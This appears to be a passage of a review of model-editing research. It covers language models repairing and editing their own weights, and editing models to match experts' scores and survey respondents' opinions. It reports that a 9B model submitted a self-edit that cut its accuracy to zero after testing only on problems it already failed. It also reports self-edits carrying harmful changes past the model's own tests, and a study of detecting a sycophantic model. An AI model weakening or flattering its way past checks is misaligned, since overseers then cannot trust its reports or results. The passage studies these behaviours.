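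It found a weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median for its matrix, while no other output matrix had a weight more than 162 times its median. It then capped extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%. On six image benchmarks not used in the session, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's accuracy.

The model did not copy the answer from its healthy weights. The software did not block access to the files containing those weights, but Fan and colleagues checked that none of the session's code had opened them, and the new values in the damaged rows were uncorrelated with the originals. However, noise this strong is easy to spot, and they used it because weaker noise did not break the model.

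The smaller models in the family failed at both tasks. The 2B model made no edit, and most of its code didn't run. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their own weights. The 4B model eventually withdrew its edits, while the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this better than the self-improvement task. In the self-improvement task, the 27B model also withdrew its edit to itself at the token limit that all four sizes shared. It succeeded only in sessions with shorter answers and more tests.

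### What a search by experiment checks

This kind of search accepts whatever passes its tests, which measure complete answers written by the edited model. ROME searches for a value that, passed through the later layers, makes the new answer likely after the edit prompt, but its objective doesn't measure what the model writes after that answer.

But the search protects only the abilities it tests. MEMIT's preservation term covers a broad sample of ordinary text, though imperfectly, whereas the 27B model's sessions tested edits only on mathematics. An edit that made the model worse at French could have passed. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have detected any loss of ability.

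Passing a test also doesn't show that every part of an edit is needed. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0%, compared with 33.0% when they applied all 20 changes. The other 19 changes were harmful, but the model's own tests had not separated their harm from the edit's benefit.

### Expert judgement and personal opinions

Editing has worked less well for behaviour that depends on a person's judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B match the scores that nine individual experts had given business proposals on questions such as technical validity and market size. They used AlphaEdit with a few examples and a description of each expert's background.

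On average across the experts, the model matched the expert's score exactly 16% of the time before editing and 29% afterwards. The figure was 27% with examples in the prompt and 33% with low-rank fine-tuning. AlphaEdit beat fine-tuning for five experts, by at most 5 points, but lost by 26 points for another. Adding the experts' statements of their criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. They wrote these statements after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be partly rationalisations.

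Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PERSONAEDIT*, edited the same model to answer opinion surveys as a particular respondent would. They made about 200 edits for each of 30 people and tested the model on other questions. To use a locate-then-edit method, they had to find a subject in every question. For a question about how much the respondent worries about terrorism, the subject is "victim of a terrorist attack" and the new answer is "Worry a little". The key identifies the topic but not the person, so each respondent needs a separate edited model.

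The table compares accuracy with and without a prompt that gives the person's demographic details and three similar past answers:

| Model | No prompt | With prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 44.6 |
| The same, edited | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.6 | 51.5 |

Editing improved accuracy for all 30 people, but only to about the level of the prompt alone. GPT-5.4 mini came within a point of the edited model without any information about the respondents. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from learning which answers are common, or how to state an answer in the expected form. Testing each edited model on a different respondent's answers would show how much of the gain is specific to the individual.

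On questions with ordered options, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.0%, but the average error barely changed, from 1.073 to 1.067. The edited model matched more answers exactly, but its answers were not noticeably closer to people's views on average.

### A compact cause and a clear score

Repetition was a good target because one simple change could reduce it everywhere, and because software can check mathematics answers thousands of times. The cause does not have to be in one place, as the bias edit shows, but it does have to be simple enough for a search to find.

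Survey answers are also easy to score, so a clear score is not enough for editing to work well. A person's opinions on terrorism, taxes and religion may have no common cause in the weights. If so, each edit can help only with questions similar to the one it was made for. Scores for expert judgement are also less reliable, because experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

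Social behaviour can have a compact cause. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports one for models declining requests, and Fan and colleagues liken some of their edits to those in that paper. But such a cause may be hard to find. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to identify which of two small models was sycophantic, meaning it flattered its user. Astra failed in all four attempts when given only the weights. When also given the models' attention patterns, it was right in all three attempts, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

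The studies also used different methods, which makes the comparison uncertain. The successful edits came from long searches with repeated tests, while both studies of personal judgement applied a method built for facts. Running a search like Astra's on the survey task, with a respondent's past answers as practice problems, would show whether the weak results come from the behaviour or the method.
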